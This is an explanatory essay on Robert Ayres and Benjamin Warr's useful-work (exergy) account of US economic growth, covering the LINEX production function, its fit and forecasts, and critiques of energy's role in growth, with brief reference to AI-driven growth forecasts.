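# Ayres and Warr's useful-work account of economic growth, and whether energy supply would limit AI-driven growth

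## Growth accounting, exergy and the measurement of useful work

The useful-work account of growth is an attempt to explain economic growth by measuring the physical work and heat that economies get from energy. Robert Ayres (1932–2023), an American physicist who turned to economics, developed it with Benjamin Warr at INSEAD, a business school in Fontainebleau, France. In papers from 2002 on, and in their 2009 book *The Economic Growth Engine*, they claimed that most of what economists credit to "technical progress" is really a rise in useful work, meaning the work and heat that reach the point of use. By their estimate, useful work, capital and labour together reproduce US economic growth almost exactly from 1900 to the mid-1970s, and leave only about 12% of growth unexplained after that. If they were right, growth depends on a quantity with physical limits, which would bear on forecasts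 that artificial intelligence could raise world growth to about 30% a year.

### Growth accounting and the Solow residual

Growth accounting splits the growth of output among the inputs that produce it. Suppose an economy's output grows by 3% in a year, its capital (machines, buildings, vehicles) by 3% and its hours of labour by 1%. With a weight of 0.3 on capital growth and 0.7 on labour growth, capital accounts for 0.9 percentage points of output growth and labour for 0.7, or 1.6 together. The other 1.4 points have no measured source. Economists call this remainder the Solow residual, after Robert Solow, or total factor productivity.

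The same sum follows from a production function, a formula that gives output from the quantities of inputs. The simplest common one is

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

where Y is output, K capital, L labour and A a multiplier. The growth rate of A is the residual. Each exponent is an output elasticity: the percentage rise in output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. Nobody observes elasticities directly, so economists usually read them off the national accounts. Labour gets around 70% of US national income and the owners of capital get the rest, as Ayres and Warr (2005), in *Accounting for growth*, note. In a textbook competitive economy each input earns what it adds to output, so its elasticity equals its share of income.

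Economists in the 1950s found that growth in capital could account for only about one eighth of the growth in US output per worker, which left a very large residual. Ayres and Warr (2002) start from this history in *Accounting for Growth*. They objected that economics had no convincing independent measure of technical progress. It was measured as the residual, so it also included any error in measuring capital or labour.

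Adding energy as a third input explains little more of the growth. Payments for fuel are a few percent of output, and in one illustration Ayres and Warr gave energy a weight of 0.04. Energy growth of 3% a year would then explain about a tenth of a percentage point of annual output growth. Whether such a small payment shows that energy matters little is disputed, but a larger weight would not have closed the gap either. US output grew faster over the century than capital, labour or energy, and a weighted average of their growth rates cannot exceed the highest of them. Ayres and Warr needed an input that had grown faster than energy. Useful work had grown faster because engines, power stations and furnaces had become much more efficient at converting fuel into work.

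### Energy and exergy

When people use energy, it changes form and the total stays the same, but less of it can do work. The ocean holds an enormous amount of heat, yet a ship cannot run its engine on it, because a heat engine needs a difference in temperature and the ocean is close to the temperature of its surroundings. By contrast, a good motor turns 90% to 95% of the electricity it receives into motion, according to *Mass, Exergy, Efficiency in the US Economy* (Ayres, 2005). Once that energy has ended up as heat in slightly warmer factory air, all of it still exists, but almost none of it could turn the motor again.

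Exergy is the maximum work that a quantity of energy or material can do as it comes into equilibrium with its surroundings. Every real process destroys some exergy.

For fuels, the distinction between energy and exergy hardly changes the numbers, since the exergy of coal is about 1.09 times its heat content and that of natural gas about 1.04 times. The distinction matters much more for the heat a furnace delivers. Furse (2025), in *Are there biophysical limits to technical change?*, gives the example of an oil furnace with an energy efficiency of 85%. The oil burns at around 2,000°C, but the furnace uses it to heat rooms to perhaps 21°C. When it is freezing outside, even an ideal engine running between the warm room and the cold street could turn only about 7% of the room's heat into work (1 − 273/294, with temperatures in kelvin). The furnace therefore has an exergy efficiency of about 6%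 (85% × 7%), which means it loses about 94% of the fuel's capacity to do work. Furse points out that a plant could have used the same fuel to generate electricity first and then heated houses with the leftover heat.

### From coal to light

Energy statistics mostly cover energy only up to the point of sale, while useful work is measured one stage later. *Energy Rebound as a Potential Threat to a Low-Carbon Future* (Brockway, Saunders and colleagues, 2017) includes a diagram of these stages for a lamp, which Furse reproduces and works through. Coal with 0.27 units of exergy goes into a power station (the primary stage), the customer receives 0.08 units as electricity (the final stage), and the bulb gives off 0.02 units as light (the useful stage).

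The bulb therefore has an exergy efficiency of 0.02/0.08, or 25%, which is good for a lamp, and the whole chain has an efficiency of 0.02/0.27, or 7.4%. Incandescent bulbs, which lit most of the twentieth century, reached about 5% at best. With an incandescent bulb, the same power station would have delivered about 1.5% of the coal's exergy as light.

### Building the US series

Robert Ayres, Leslie Ayres and Warr (2002), in *Exergy, Power and Work in the US Economy, 1900-1998*, tried to do this for a whole country over a century. They started with the usual inputs of fossil fuels, hydropower and nuclear heat, and added fuelwood and crops, including the feed of horses and mules, which most energy statistics leave out. This gave them one total for commercial energy and a broader one that includes biomass. The two totals were far apart in 1900 but are close today.

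Ayres and colleagues next sorted the inputs by use into muscle work, electricity generation, other mechanical work (mainly transport and factory engines), and heat at high, medium and low temperature. They left out human muscle work as too small to matter. Nobody had compiled US statistics in this way before, so they had to infer much of the breakdown. For steam engines before 1917, they assumed that each class of engine burned coal in proportion to its total horsepower. For industrial heat, they used 1972 survey data, in which roughly half the heat had to be hotter than 600°C, and assumed that this proportion had held throughout the century.

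Then they needed an efficiency for each use in each year. Draught animals got a flat 4%, or 25 units of feed for one unit of work. An older source had 5.4%, and the paper's comment on the choice is "right or wrong". By 1900 it made little difference to the total. For everything else the efficiencies rose, in some cases a great deal:

| Exergy efficiency, % | 1900 | 1970 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
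| Electricity generation and distribution | 3.8 | 32.5 | 33.3 |
| Other mechanical work | 3 | 9.3 | 13.4 |
| High-temperature industrial heat | 7 | 20 | 25 |
| Medium-temperature industrial heat | 5 | 14 | 20 |
| Low-temperature space heat | 0.25 | 2 | 3 |

These rows are not equally reliable. The electricity row is solid because utilities reported both the fuel they burned and the power they sold. Generating a kilowatt-hour took 90,000 British thermal units of fuel in 1900 and about 10,000 by the end of the century, a fall that Ayres and Warr round to tenfold. Over roughly the same period, US electricity consumption rose more than 1,300-fold. Nearly all the gain in efficiency came before 1960. After that, the average stayed at about 33% because, Ayres explains, the steel in boilers and turbines could not withstand higher temperatures. Plants that pair a gas turbine with a steam turbine can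 exceed 60%, though he considered their need for very clean gas a serious drawback.

Efficiency is harder to estimate for road vehicles. Ayres and colleagues started from a US Environmental Protection Agency figure of 8.33% for 1989 and varied it with average miles per gallon for other years. A different analysis of cars from about 1990 implied 15% to 16%, but they preferred the lower figure because much more economical cars already existed. Under their method, a lighter car raises measured efficiency even if its engine converts fuel no better than before, and they attribute most of the improvement in fuel economy after 1972 to reduced weight.

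For high-temperature heat, they assumed that all of manufacturing had improved about threefold, as the steel industry had, and worked back from 20% to 7%. The medium-temperature figures have even weaker support. They cite a British study for the 14%, but also say that boilers had changed little, which is hard to reconcile with a rise from 5% to 20%.

Ayres and colleagues acknowledge that their efficiency estimates for space heating are mostly guesswork. They had a 1975 American Physical Society estimate of 6% for a central furnace, in line with the rough calculation for the oil furnace. They guessed that the heating systems of 1900 were half as efficient, then lowered both figures to account for draughty houses, to 2% in 1970 and 0.25% in 1900. The resulting eightfold improvement has almost no data behind it, but it has a limited effect on the national figure because the efficiencies are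 so low. Suppose half the fuel of 1900 heated houses and the other half was used at 5% efficiency. Raising the guess for houses from 0.25% to 1% would lift the national figure from about 2.6% to 3%. The multiple by which efficiency grew over the century would then shrink by about an eighth, which would not overturn the series.

The last step is to calculate useful work, U, by multiplying the exergy going to each use by the efficiency of that use and adding up the results. U divided by the total exergy input is the exergy efficiency of the whole economy, f.

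Warr (2006) describes this ratio as a quantitative measure of the state of technology. Much of its appeal as such a measure is that it is calculated from engineering data, independently of the growth figures it is meant to explain. But f can also change when no machine improves. If an economy sends half its fuel to power stations that are 33% efficient and half to house heating that is 3% efficient, its f is 18%. Moving a tenth of all its fuel from heating to power stations raises f to 21% with the same equipment. A similar shift happened in the United States, where heat was once by far the largest use of fossil fuel but by the end of the century took around a third, about the same as electricity generation.

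### How efficient was the economy as a whole?

In 1900 no use in the table was more than 7% efficient, so the national figure must have been lower than that. By the end of the century, a third of fossil fuel went to power stations that were 33% efficient. This alone contributed roughly 11 percentage points to the national figure, and transport and industrial heat added several more.

This calculation counts electricity as useful work once it reaches the customer. The original series did the same, on the grounds that electricity converts into almost any other kind of work with little loss. In the lamp example, this method would stop at 0.08 and put the chain's efficiency at 30%, whereas following the electricity into the bulb gives 7.4%. The shortcut works fairly well for motors but not for refrigerators, whose efficiency the physicists' study put at 4% in 1970.

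Ayres later calculated the totals both ways. He found that the efficiency of electricity use had barely risen in a hundred years. Individual devices got better, but a growing share of the power went to air conditioning and electric heating, which are very inefficient. Counting this stage therefore lowers the level of useful work. It should also slow the measured growth of useful work somewhat, because it shrinks the contribution of electricity, which grew fastest. Warr, Ayres and colleagues added the revision to their database when they extended the work to Britain, Japan and Austria in *Energy use and economic development*, and reported that it did not change their general conclusions.

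Other researchers have since redone the US figures. *Divergence of trends in US and UK aggregate exergy efficiencies 1960-2010* criticises the earlier national studies for inconsistent methods and "sometimes coarse assumptions", and refines the treatment of electricity and transport in particular. One later estimate, in *How peaking of exergy efficiency may lead to rising energy demand*, puts the United States at 11%, slightly below China's 12%. Both the level of f at the end of the century and the size of its rise therefore depend heavily on where the accounting stops between fuel and final use. Including the losses in devices that use electricity hardly changes the figure for 1900, when little fuel went into power stations, but it lowers the later figures considerably.

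### Output as energy, efficiency and a third factor

With useful work in hand, one can write output as a product of three terms:

Y = E × f × g

Here E is the energy input, f = U/E is the efficiency, and g = Y/U is the output per unit of useful work. The growth rate of output is then close to the sum of the growth rates of E, f and g. If output grows by 3% while energy input grows by 1.5% and efficiency by 1%, g must grow by about 0.5%.

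The equation Y = E × (U/E) × (Y/U) is true whatever the data are, because E and U cancel. It would still hold if U stood for annual rainfall instead of useful work. Ayres and Warr themselves call it "merely a definition". A good fit to the equation is therefore not evidence that useful work causes growth, or evidence of anything else.

The data show that g was not constant. Until about 1970 useful work grew faster than US output, so output per unit of useful work fell. Then the trend reversed. Warr and colleagues found the same turn in all four countries in the early 1970s, around the time of the first oil crisis. A theory of growth has to explain why g changes. Ayres and Warr proposed that it depends on the amounts of capital, labour and useful work. For the exact form they used the LINEX (linear-exponential) production function, which the physicist Reiner Kümmel and his colleagues had devised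 for energy.

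## The Ayres–Warr growth model and its fit to US history

Before they fitted any equation, Ayres and Warr had a reason to expect useful work to drive growth. They pictured growth as a loop, the "growth engine," in which cheaper energy leads to more production, which makes energy cheaper still.

### The growth engine

As Ayres and Warr described it in 2002, the loop starts when new discoveries, larger plants or experience in running them make fuel or power cheaper. Goods then cost less to make, competition pushes prices down, and customers buy more. Most of what they spend ends up as wages, so wages rise, which gives employers a stronger reason to replace workers with engines and fuel. Larger scale and further experience then cut costs again.

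In *The Economic Growth Engine* (2009), Ayres and Warr trace the loop back to eighteenth-century coal mines, where horses fed on oats worked the pumps that kept the mines dry. The first steam engines were crude, but they could burn coal from the mine, which made them cheaper to run than horses. This lowered the price of coal, ironmakers switched to it from charcoal, and iron became plentiful. The clearest twentieth-century case is electricity, whose price fell as power stations became more efficient, while consumption soared.

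The loop works through prices, but Warr and Ayres (2006), in *Economic growth, technological progress and energy use in the US*, point out that there are almost no direct data on the cost of useful work outside electricity. Drivers pay for petrol, for example, but nobody records a price for the car's motion. Ayres and Warr therefore estimated the quantity of useful work and used that in a production function. They chose useful work as an input because of the loop, but the equation they fitted to the century's data does not include the loop itself.

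### Why raw energy cannot remove the residual

Ayres and Warr's argument against using raw energy as an input relies on two conditions that economists commonly impose on a production function. One is constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. The other is that no elasticity is negative, so more of an input never lowers output.

Together these conditions mean that output cannot grow by a larger factor than the fastest-growing input. Suppose that input rose twelvefold over a century. If all the inputs had risen twelvefold, output would have too. The others rose by less, and having less of them cannot raise output, so output can have risen at most twelvefold. This holds for any formula that meets the two conditions.

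US output grew by about 3.3% a year from 1900 to 1998, faster than capital, labour or energy, and ended the period more than twenty times as large. No constant-returns function of those three inputs can reproduce that growth without a residual. Ayres and Warr therefore dropped raw energy as an input in their 2005 paper. This is a better reason for dropping it than a poor statistical fit, which a different formula might fix.

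Useful work grew faster than output until about 1970, so the ceiling does not rule it out, but the same would be true of any other series that grew fast enough. Whether useful work could reproduce the actual path of output depended on the formula and the data.

### The LINEX function

In the notation of Ayres and Warr's 2002 paper, the LINEX function with useful work in place of energy is

Y = A × U × exp[aL/U − b(U + L)/K]

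where exp is the exponential function and A, a and b are constants to estimate from the data. The 2005 version has the same three constants. K, L and U are index numbers that equal 1 in 1900. Without that convention, U + L would add joules to hours of labour, and choosing a different base year would give a somewhat different function.

Doubling all three inputs leaves the ratios in the brackets unchanged and doubles the U in front, so the function has constant returns. To find the elasticities, take logarithms:

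ln Y = ln A + ln U + aL/U − b(U + L)/K

Capital appears only in the last term. A 1% rise in K shrinks that term by about 1%, which raises output by b(U + L)/K percent. The same reasoning for the other inputs gives:

- capital: b(U + L)/K
- labour: aL/U − bL/K
- useful work: 1 − aL/U − bU/K

These add up to 1, as constant returns to scale require. The 2002 paper prints the capital elasticity as bL/K, without the U. This must be a mistake, because the three elasticities would then add up to less than 1.

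Kümmel had worked in the opposite direction, first choosing plausible elasticities and then integrating them to get the function. His elasticity of capital falls if firms add machines without the workers and energy to run them, and his elasticity of labour falls as powered machines take over workers' tasks. The simpler Cobb-Douglas function has fixed exponents, so its elasticities never change. Ayres and Warr thought that unrealistic for a century of technological change.

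This illustration uses round numbers rather than Ayres and Warr's estimates, with a set to 0.5 and b to 0.15. In 1900, when every index is 1, the elasticities are 0.30 for capital, 0.35 for labour and 0.35 for useful work. If capital then grows twelvefold, labour threefold and useful work 36-fold, the elasticity of capital rises to 0.49 and that of useful work to 0.51, while labour's drops almost to zero. Even with no term for technical progress, output in the model grows about nineteenfold, which is close to what happened in the United States.

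### Limits of the function

The function behaves oddly when one input grows far faster than the others, which matters if AI multiplies capital or labour without multiplying energy. The calculations here follow from the formula but are not Ayres and Warr's.

If capital grows without limit while useful work and labour stay fixed, the term b(U + L)/K shrinks to zero. That term starts out equal to the elasticity of capital, so output can rise at most by a factor of e to the power of that initial elasticity. If the initial elasticity is 0.3, unlimited capital can raise output by at most 35%. A Cobb-Douglas function with the same initial elasticity has no such ceiling, and a thousandfold increase in capital would raise output about eightfold.

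If labour grows while capital and useful work stay fixed, aL/U rises until the elasticity of useful work, 1 − aL/U − bU/K, turns negative. With the round numbers above for the end of the century, this happens once labour has grown about thirteenfold. Beyond that point, the formula implies that extra useful work would reduce output. The function is not valid in that range, so this result is not a forecast.

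### How well it fits

To estimate the constants, Ayres and Warr had a computer search for the values that gave the smallest squared error, while keeping all the elasticities non-negative. They reported these results for 1900–1998:

| Function | Energy input | Mean squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas | Commercial energy | 28 | 5.3 |
| LINEX | Commercial energy | 22.9 | 4.8 |
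| LINEX | Total exergy, including biomass | 34.5 | 5.9 |
| LINEX | Useful work, without animals | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| LINEX | Useful work, with animals | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The square root gives the rough size of a typical error, in multiples of output in 1900. The typical error is about 5 with raw energy and less than 1 with useful work, while output ended the century at more than 20 times its 1900 level. Nearly all the improvement comes from replacing raw energy with useful work, since LINEX with raw energy fits about as badly as Cobb-Douglas.

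Ayres and Warr's function has only three constants and, unlike ordinary growth accounting, no residual or time trend. Yet it follows US output closely until the mid-1970s, apart from brief disruptions such as wars. That is impressive for so simple a function, since the economy changed enormously in those years, from horses to cars and from steam engines to electric motors.

However, a low average error doesn't show that the model fits the early decades well, because an error of 0.9 is about 4% of output in 1998 but nearly all of output in 1900. The difference between 3.6 and 0.9 also depends on the work of horses and mules, which mattered mainly in those decades. Correlations don't help in choosing between the inputs, because Ayres and Warr reported values between 0.97 and 0.99 for all four LINEX versions, including the two that fit badly.

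Ayres and Warr also used the Durbin-Watson statistic to check whether the errors were random. It is close to 2 when the errors show no pattern from year to year and close to 0 when each year's error resembles the last. For 1900–1975 they got 0.24 and treated it as a pass. This seems to conflict with their 2009 book, where they call a value under 1.5 "cause for alarm" and take a very small one to suggest a missing variable. The book's LINEX fit for the United States has an acceptable value of 1.72 before the Second World War but only 0.15 after it.

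### Constants that change over time

The papers of 2002 and 2005 plot the elasticities but do not print the fitted values of a and b. Ayres and Warr do give coefficients in the book, but for a looser model. They fitted 1900–1940 and 1947–2005 separately and let both parameters drift within each period. They also wrote the function as

Y = U × exp[a(2 − (L + U)/K) + ab(L/U − 1)]

which is the same function with the constants regrouped so that output equals 1 in 1900. The a in this version does the job of b in the earlier one. According to the book's coefficients, it rises from about 0.03 in 1900 to 0.06 in 1940, then from 0.15 in 1947 to 0.19 in 2005.

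That is a sixfold change in a parameter that was originally constant, and it weakens the test. The ceiling on growth applies only if the function stays the same. Once its parameters change over time, the formula depends on time again, and those changes can reflect technical progress. Kümmel and colleagues had already matched output in the United States, West Germany and Japan almost perfectly over about three decades, using changing parameters and raw energy instead of useful work.

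Ayres and Warr report that the fit is only slightly worse with each parameter fixed at its average for each period, but they do not show that version. The 2002 and 2005 fits, which use constant parameters, are therefore better evidence for the useful-work account, even though the later curves look closer to the data.

### What the elasticities imply

In all versions, useful work has a much larger elasticity than energy's share of costs would suggest. Ayres and Warr estimate that it is up to ten times the usual figure based on cost share, but concede that this may be somewhat too high. If energy is 4% or 5% of output, ten times that share would be an elasticity of 0.4 or 0.5. The elasticity of capital ends up well above the traditional 0.3, while the elasticity of labour falls through most of the century and is very small by 2004.

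Taken literally, the labour result means one more hour of work, with no extra machines or power, adds almost nothing to output. Yet labour receives around 70% of national income. Ayres and Warr call the discrepancy "disturbing" and suggest their model overstates the elasticity of useful work and understates that of labour. They also argue that labour's share of income need not match its elasticity in a real economy, which is far from the textbook equilibrium.

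The results also depend on the choice of function. When Ayres and Warr put useful work into a Cobb-Douglas function, the elasticities for 1900–1940 were almost equal, at 0.33 for capital, 0.31 for labour and 0.35 for useful work. For 1947–2005 they were 0.78, −0.03 and 0.25. Ayres and Warr regard these regressions as spurious, and a negative elasticity for labour is implausible. But LINEX gives no negative value only because they ruled one out in advance. It seems hard to tell from the data how to divide postwar growth between capital and useful work.

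### Growth after 1975

From the mid-1970s actual output rose above the model's estimates, and by the late 1990s about 12% of the growth since then was unexplained. Ayres and Warr note that output after 1972 grew slightly faster than capital, labour and useful work. These three inputs therefore cannot fully explain growth after 1972, by the same argument that ruled out raw energy for the whole century.

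Ayres and Warr suspected information technology as one cause, and gave the example of airline reservation systems, which let airlines fill more of their seats. Another possible cause was the effort to save energy after the oil price rises of the 1970s. American cars went about twice as far on a gallon in 1989 as in 1970. In the book they added the US trade deficit, because much of the useful work behind imported products takes place abroad and does not appear in the US figures.

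Warr and Ayres (2012), in *Useful work and information as drivers of economic growth*, followed up the first idea. They separated information and communications technology from other capital, which raised the number of parameters from two to three. They report that the new function explains US growth accurately, including after 1975, and they also applied the approach to Japan.

Adding information technology is a reasonable extension, since a model of engines and furnaces would naturally leave out computers. But the extended model's fit is weaker evidence than the original fit, because Warr and Ayres already knew the size and timing of the gap when they chose the new input. The extension also changes the claim, because if growth since the 1970s needs a separate term for information technology, useful work no longer accounts for all technical progress.

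### The forecasts

In *REXS*, Warr and Ayres (2006) built a simulation of the US economy that could run several decades ahead, and the 2009 book uses a version of it to forecast to 2050. The simulation includes the growth engine, in which output adds to capital and experience, experience raises efficiency, and capital and efficiency raise output. Ayres and Warr assumed that the exergy needed per dollar of output would keep falling by 1.2% a year, its average rate of decline over the past century. They expected efficiency to follow an S-shaped curve that was already flattening.

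| Scenario | Average growth of efficiency, % a year | Average growth of US output, % a year | Range of output growth, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.40 | −1.29 | −2.97 to 0.92 |
| Middle | 0.72 | 0.38 | −1.89 to 1.75 |
| High | 1.18 | 2.20 | 1.94 to 2.63 |

Ayres and Warr's most probable forecast was that US growth would stop sometime between 2030 and 2040, because efficiency gains were getting harder to achieve and fewer jobs were left for machines to take over. They considered the high scenario technically feasible but unlikely without drastic policy changes.

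The forecasts are sensitive to efficiency growth, which differs by less than 0.8 percentage points between the low and high scenarios, while output growth differs by about 3.5. The production function alone could not produce such a large difference, because the elasticity of useful work is below 1. The rest of the difference comes from the feedback loops, which the fit to the twentieth century did not test.

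US output has grown by roughly 2% a year since 2000, despite a financial crisis and a pandemic. That is faster than in any year of the middle scenario and close to the rate in the high one. If efficiency did not rise by the 1.2% a year that the high scenario assumes, growth came from something the model leaves out. It is too early to check the predicted halt in the 2030s.

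## Does useful work explain growth or only track it?

Ayres and Warr estimate an elasticity for useful work of perhaps 0.4 or 0.5, far above energy's share of costs. Either their fit is misleading, or the standard rule that an input's elasticity should equal its cost share does not hold for energy.

### The cost-share rule

The rule comes from how firms buy inputs. A firm would keep buying fuel as long as another euro's worth added more than a euro to its output, and would stop when the last euro's worth added exactly a euro. At that point, 1% more fuel adds output worth 1% of the fuel bill. If that bill is 5% of output, output rises by 0.05%.

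Heun, Santos and colleagues (2017), in *From Theory to Econometrics to Energy Policy*, list the conditions for this result: constant returns to scale, perfect competition, and an economy in equilibrium with no surplus or scarce resources. No real economy meets them, but they point out that engineers still find the perfectly efficient heat engine useful as a benchmark, even though nobody has built one.

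Ayres and Warr reject the rule because textbooks usually prove it with an example in which bakers make bread from capital and labour, with no flour or fuel. Real production passes through many stages, and Ayres and Warr argue that the later stages multiply the productivity of the original fuel. They add that if heat and motion had market prices, payments for them would probably be a much larger share of GDP.

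A theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978, in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, counts against the first argument. In an efficient competitive economy, a small improvement in one industry raises total output in proportion to that industry's sales divided by GDP. Those sales include sales to other firms, so the measure already counts the fuel that mills use to make flour for bread. If an extra euro of fuel were worth two euros by the end of the chain, buyers would bid up its price. A long chain of production is therefore no reason to expect a large elasticity.

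The second argument is true but doesn't help much. The price of a car's motion would have to cover the car as well as the petrol, so part of the larger share would be a payment for capital.

Kümmel has a better argument, which Furse summarises. Firms cannot replace workers with cheap energy as freely as the theory assumes, because machines can use only a limited amount of power and customers want some services from people. Energy may then be worth more to a firm than it costs. However, a firm whose machines already run at full power gains nothing from extra fuel until it buys more machines. Kümmel's argument therefore better explains why losing energy could do great economic damage than why adding energy would produce growth.

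### Small and large losses

Edward Denison, a pioneer of growth accounting, calculated in 1979 that a 1% cut in energy would lower output by 0.05%. Furse extends the calculation to a 50% cut, which would lower output by only 2.5%, and considers this result absurd enough to refute the standard approach. But Hulten's theorem covers only small changes. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019), David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi show that when inputs are complements, a large loss of one lowers output by much more than its cost share suggests. Accounting for this almost tripled their estimate of the effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output.

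A simple calculation shows how much substitution matters. Suppose energy costs 5% of output and all other inputs stay fixed. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily other inputs can replace energy. It is 1 in a Cobb-Douglas function and 0 if inputs must be used in fixed proportions.

| Change in energy | Change in output, substitution 1 | Substitution 0.5 | Substitution 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
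| 1% cut | −0.05% | −0.05% | −0.05% |
| 10% cut | −0.5% | −0.6% | −0.8% |
| 50% cut | −3.4% | −4.8% | −31% |
| Doubling | +3.5% | +2.6% | +0.6% |

Denison's figure for a 1% cut holds in every column, but the cost share alone can't show whether a 50% cut would be a nuisance or a disaster. The last row is a problem for Ayres and Warr, because the harder energy is to replace, the less an economy gains from having more of it. Energy still has to keep up as other inputs grow, or it becomes scarce, but that doesn't mean it accounts for most growth.

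### Germany's loss of Russian gas

The possible loss of Russian gas, which had made up more than half of Germany's gas imports, tested these ideas in 2022. That March, Rüdiger Bachmann, Baqaee and other economists estimated in *What if?* that losing Russian energy would reduce Germany's GDP by 0.5% to 3%, assuming that gas was hard to replace. The simple cost-share rule would have given a few tenths of a percent, since gas made up only about 1% of national spending. Germany's Macroeconomic Policy Institute expected a loss of 6% or more, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz called the economists' use of such models irresponsible.

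Russia stopped gas deliveries through its main pipeline to Germany at the end of that summer. Benjamin Moll, Moritz Schularick and Georg Zachmann reviewed the outcome in *The Power of Substitution* (2023); Moll and Schularick had worked on the earlier forecast. Germany bought more gas from other countries and cut its consumption by about 20%. Energy-intensive industries such as chemicals reduced output sharply, but industrial production as a whole stayed fairly stable, and the economy had only a mild recession that winter.

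This outcome is strong evidence against the predictions of collapse but weaker evidence against Ayres and Warr. Gas supplied roughly a quarter of Germany's energy, so the country gave up about 5% of its total energy. With an elasticity of 0.4 or 0.5, that would lower output by 2% to 2.5%, within the range Bachmann and colleagues gave. An output loss of that size is hard to separate from the effects of rising interest rates, a mild winter and large government subsidies.

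### Energy as a constraint when it is scarce

David Stern and Astrid Kander applied the idea of complements to 200 years of Swedish history in *The Role of Energy in the Industrial Revolution and Modern Economic Growth* (2012). They added energy to Solow's growth model and estimated an elasticity of substitution below 1 between energy and the combination of capital and labour. In their model, scarce energy severely limits growth, but once energy is abundant, the economy behaves much as Solow described.

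They found that the expansion of energy was a major source of Swedish growth, especially before about 1950. After that, technical change that made labour more productive became the main source, though energy still played a part. *A theoretical framework to consider energy transfers within growth theory* (Leiva, Ramirez and Schramski, 2018) reaches a similar conclusion from theory, that when energy is plentiful, the limit on growth is the supply of workers and machines to use it.

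Stern and Kander's account seems more convincing than Ayres and Warr's for recent decades. It explains why energy is cheap and why losing most of it would still be ruinous, without assuming that markets have mispriced it for a century. But it doesn't explain technical change, which Ayres and Warr set out to do.

### How much a close fit can show

The main evidence for a large elasticity is how closely LINEX follows US output. Output, capital and energy all rose for most of the century, though, and many different formulas can fit series that rise together. Ayres and Warr themselves cite an example by Bruce Hannon and John Joyce, who fitted three simple functions to data for 1929–1969 in their 1981 paper *Energy and technical progress*:

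| Inputs | Estimated weights | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and energy | 0.031 and 0.976 | 0.99895 |
| Capital and electricity | 0.990 and almost 0 | 0.99464 |
| Capital and labour | 0.234 and 0.852 | 0.99495 |

All three fits are nearly perfect, since a perfect fit would have an R² of 1. Yet energy accounts for almost all the growth in the first version, and electricity accounts for almost none in the second. Ayres and Warr conclude that econometrics cannot be relied on to pick the best production function, which applies to their own function too.

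Heun and colleagues found the same problem in data for Portugal and the United Kingdom from 1960 to 2009. Their function combines two inputs first, then combines the result with the third. When capital and labour were combined first, the estimated elasticity of energy in the UK jumped from about 0 to about 1 around 2008. With either of the other orders, it stayed near 0. The jump appeared in all 1,000 refits of the capital-and-labour-first version to randomly altered copies of the data, so an estimate can look very stable and still depend on an arbitrary choice of formula.

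Heun and colleagues' results for Portugal are harder to reconcile with Ayres and Warr's account. With ordinary measures of the inputs, energy had an elasticity of about 0.35. When they measured energy as useful work and adjusted capital and labour for quality, the elasticity fell below 0.1, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.3.

Furse's more general criticism starts from the fact that national income equals wages plus profits by definition. If the two shares are steady and pay rises smoothly, a Cobb-Douglas function with a time trend will fit well whatever the technology is. In simulations where researchers knew the true technology, the fitted function gave them the income shares rather than the technology. The criticism doesn't apply directly to LINEX, which has no time trend in its original form and gives weights far from income shares. But useful work may just be replacing the time trend,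 since it grew at about the right rate.

Furse ran a simple regression on world data to show how easily such results arise, and got weights of 0.073 for labour, 0.244 for capital and 0.683 for useful work. Three well-known patterns are enough to produce roughly these weights: capital grows about as fast as output, labour grows more slowly, and useful work stays roughly in proportion to output. Any theory that predicts these patterns would therefore pass the same test.

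The original test was still informative, because raw energy failed it and useful work could have too. The close fit is a reason to take useful work seriously, but it is weak evidence of how much growth useful work caused.

### Which causes which?

Richer people drive more and heat larger homes, so growth could be raising useful work instead of the other way round. Furse compared 101 countries and found that useful work per worker and output per worker are closely correlated (R² above 0.9 in logarithms). No country in the sample combined high productivity with little useful work. This suggests that a rich economy needs a lot of useful work, but the same pattern would appear if useful work were largely a consequence of wealth.

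Ayres and Warr concede that energy use and useful work respond quickly to economic conditions, while capital takes years to adjust. In a recession, factories switch off machines long before they scrap them. This alone would make useful work follow the ups and downs of output more closely than capital does.

Economists often study the direction of causation with Granger tests. Energy use "Granger-causes" output if past energy use improves a forecast of output that already takes past output into account. The results depend on how energy is measured. Ayres and Warr report that Stern got ambiguous results for the United States when he added up the heat content of fuels. When he gave more weight to higher-quality fuels such as electricity, he found that energy use led to growth.

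Warr and Ayres ran their own tests in 2010, in *Evidence of causality between the quantity and quality of energy consumption and economic growth*. For the United States from 1946 to 2000, they found causality from both exergy and useful work to GDP, and none in the other direction. This supports the claim that useful work drives growth, but it fits poorly with the growth engine, in which higher output also increases energy use.

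The wider literature is less favourable. In *Is There Really Granger Causality Between Energy Use and Output?* (2014), Stephan Bruns, Christian Gross and Stern combined the results of many such studies. After allowing for publication bias and for models with too many parameters for their small samples, they found no genuine effect in the literature as a whole. In studies that controlled for energy prices, they found a robust effect of output on energy use.

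Even a clear result would show only that one series helps to predict another, not that it causes it. For example, a firm that orders fuel before a planned expansion would make energy appear to cause growth. Events that changed energy supply for reasons unrelated to growth, like the German gas cut, provide better evidence, but they are rare and usually short.

### Has the residual only been renamed?

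Efficiency rises because people learn to build better turbines, engines and furnaces. A critic could therefore say that knowledge still causes growth, and that Ayres and Warr have merely moved its contribution from the residual into useful work.

Ayres and Warr would accept part of this. In their book, they trace technical change to human motives such as solving a particular problem, overcoming scarcity or getting rich, and sometimes to accident. They treat useful work as an intermediate product that one part of the economy makes with capital and labour and another part uses. They claim that knowledge raises output mainly by improving the conversion of energy into work. Engineers can measure this improvement, so the claim can be tested in a way that a residual can't, since a residual is defined as whatever growth the other inputs leave unexplained.

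The claim also implies that advances which do not improve energy conversion should have added little to growth, and this can be checked. Ayres and Warr accept the implication. They argue that twentieth-century medicine improved the quality of life without much direct effect on output, and that cinema, radio and television partly replaced older entertainment such as theatres and circuses.

It is hard to believe that more efficient energy conversion accounted for nearly all technical progress before 1975. Healthier people lose fewer days to illness and have longer careers in which to use their skills. Better crop varieties, container shipping and new ways of organising a factory also raised output, and only part of their effect could show up as more efficient engines. Ayres and Warr did more than rename technical progress. They measured one important kind of it, but their data do not show that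 it was nearly the only kind.

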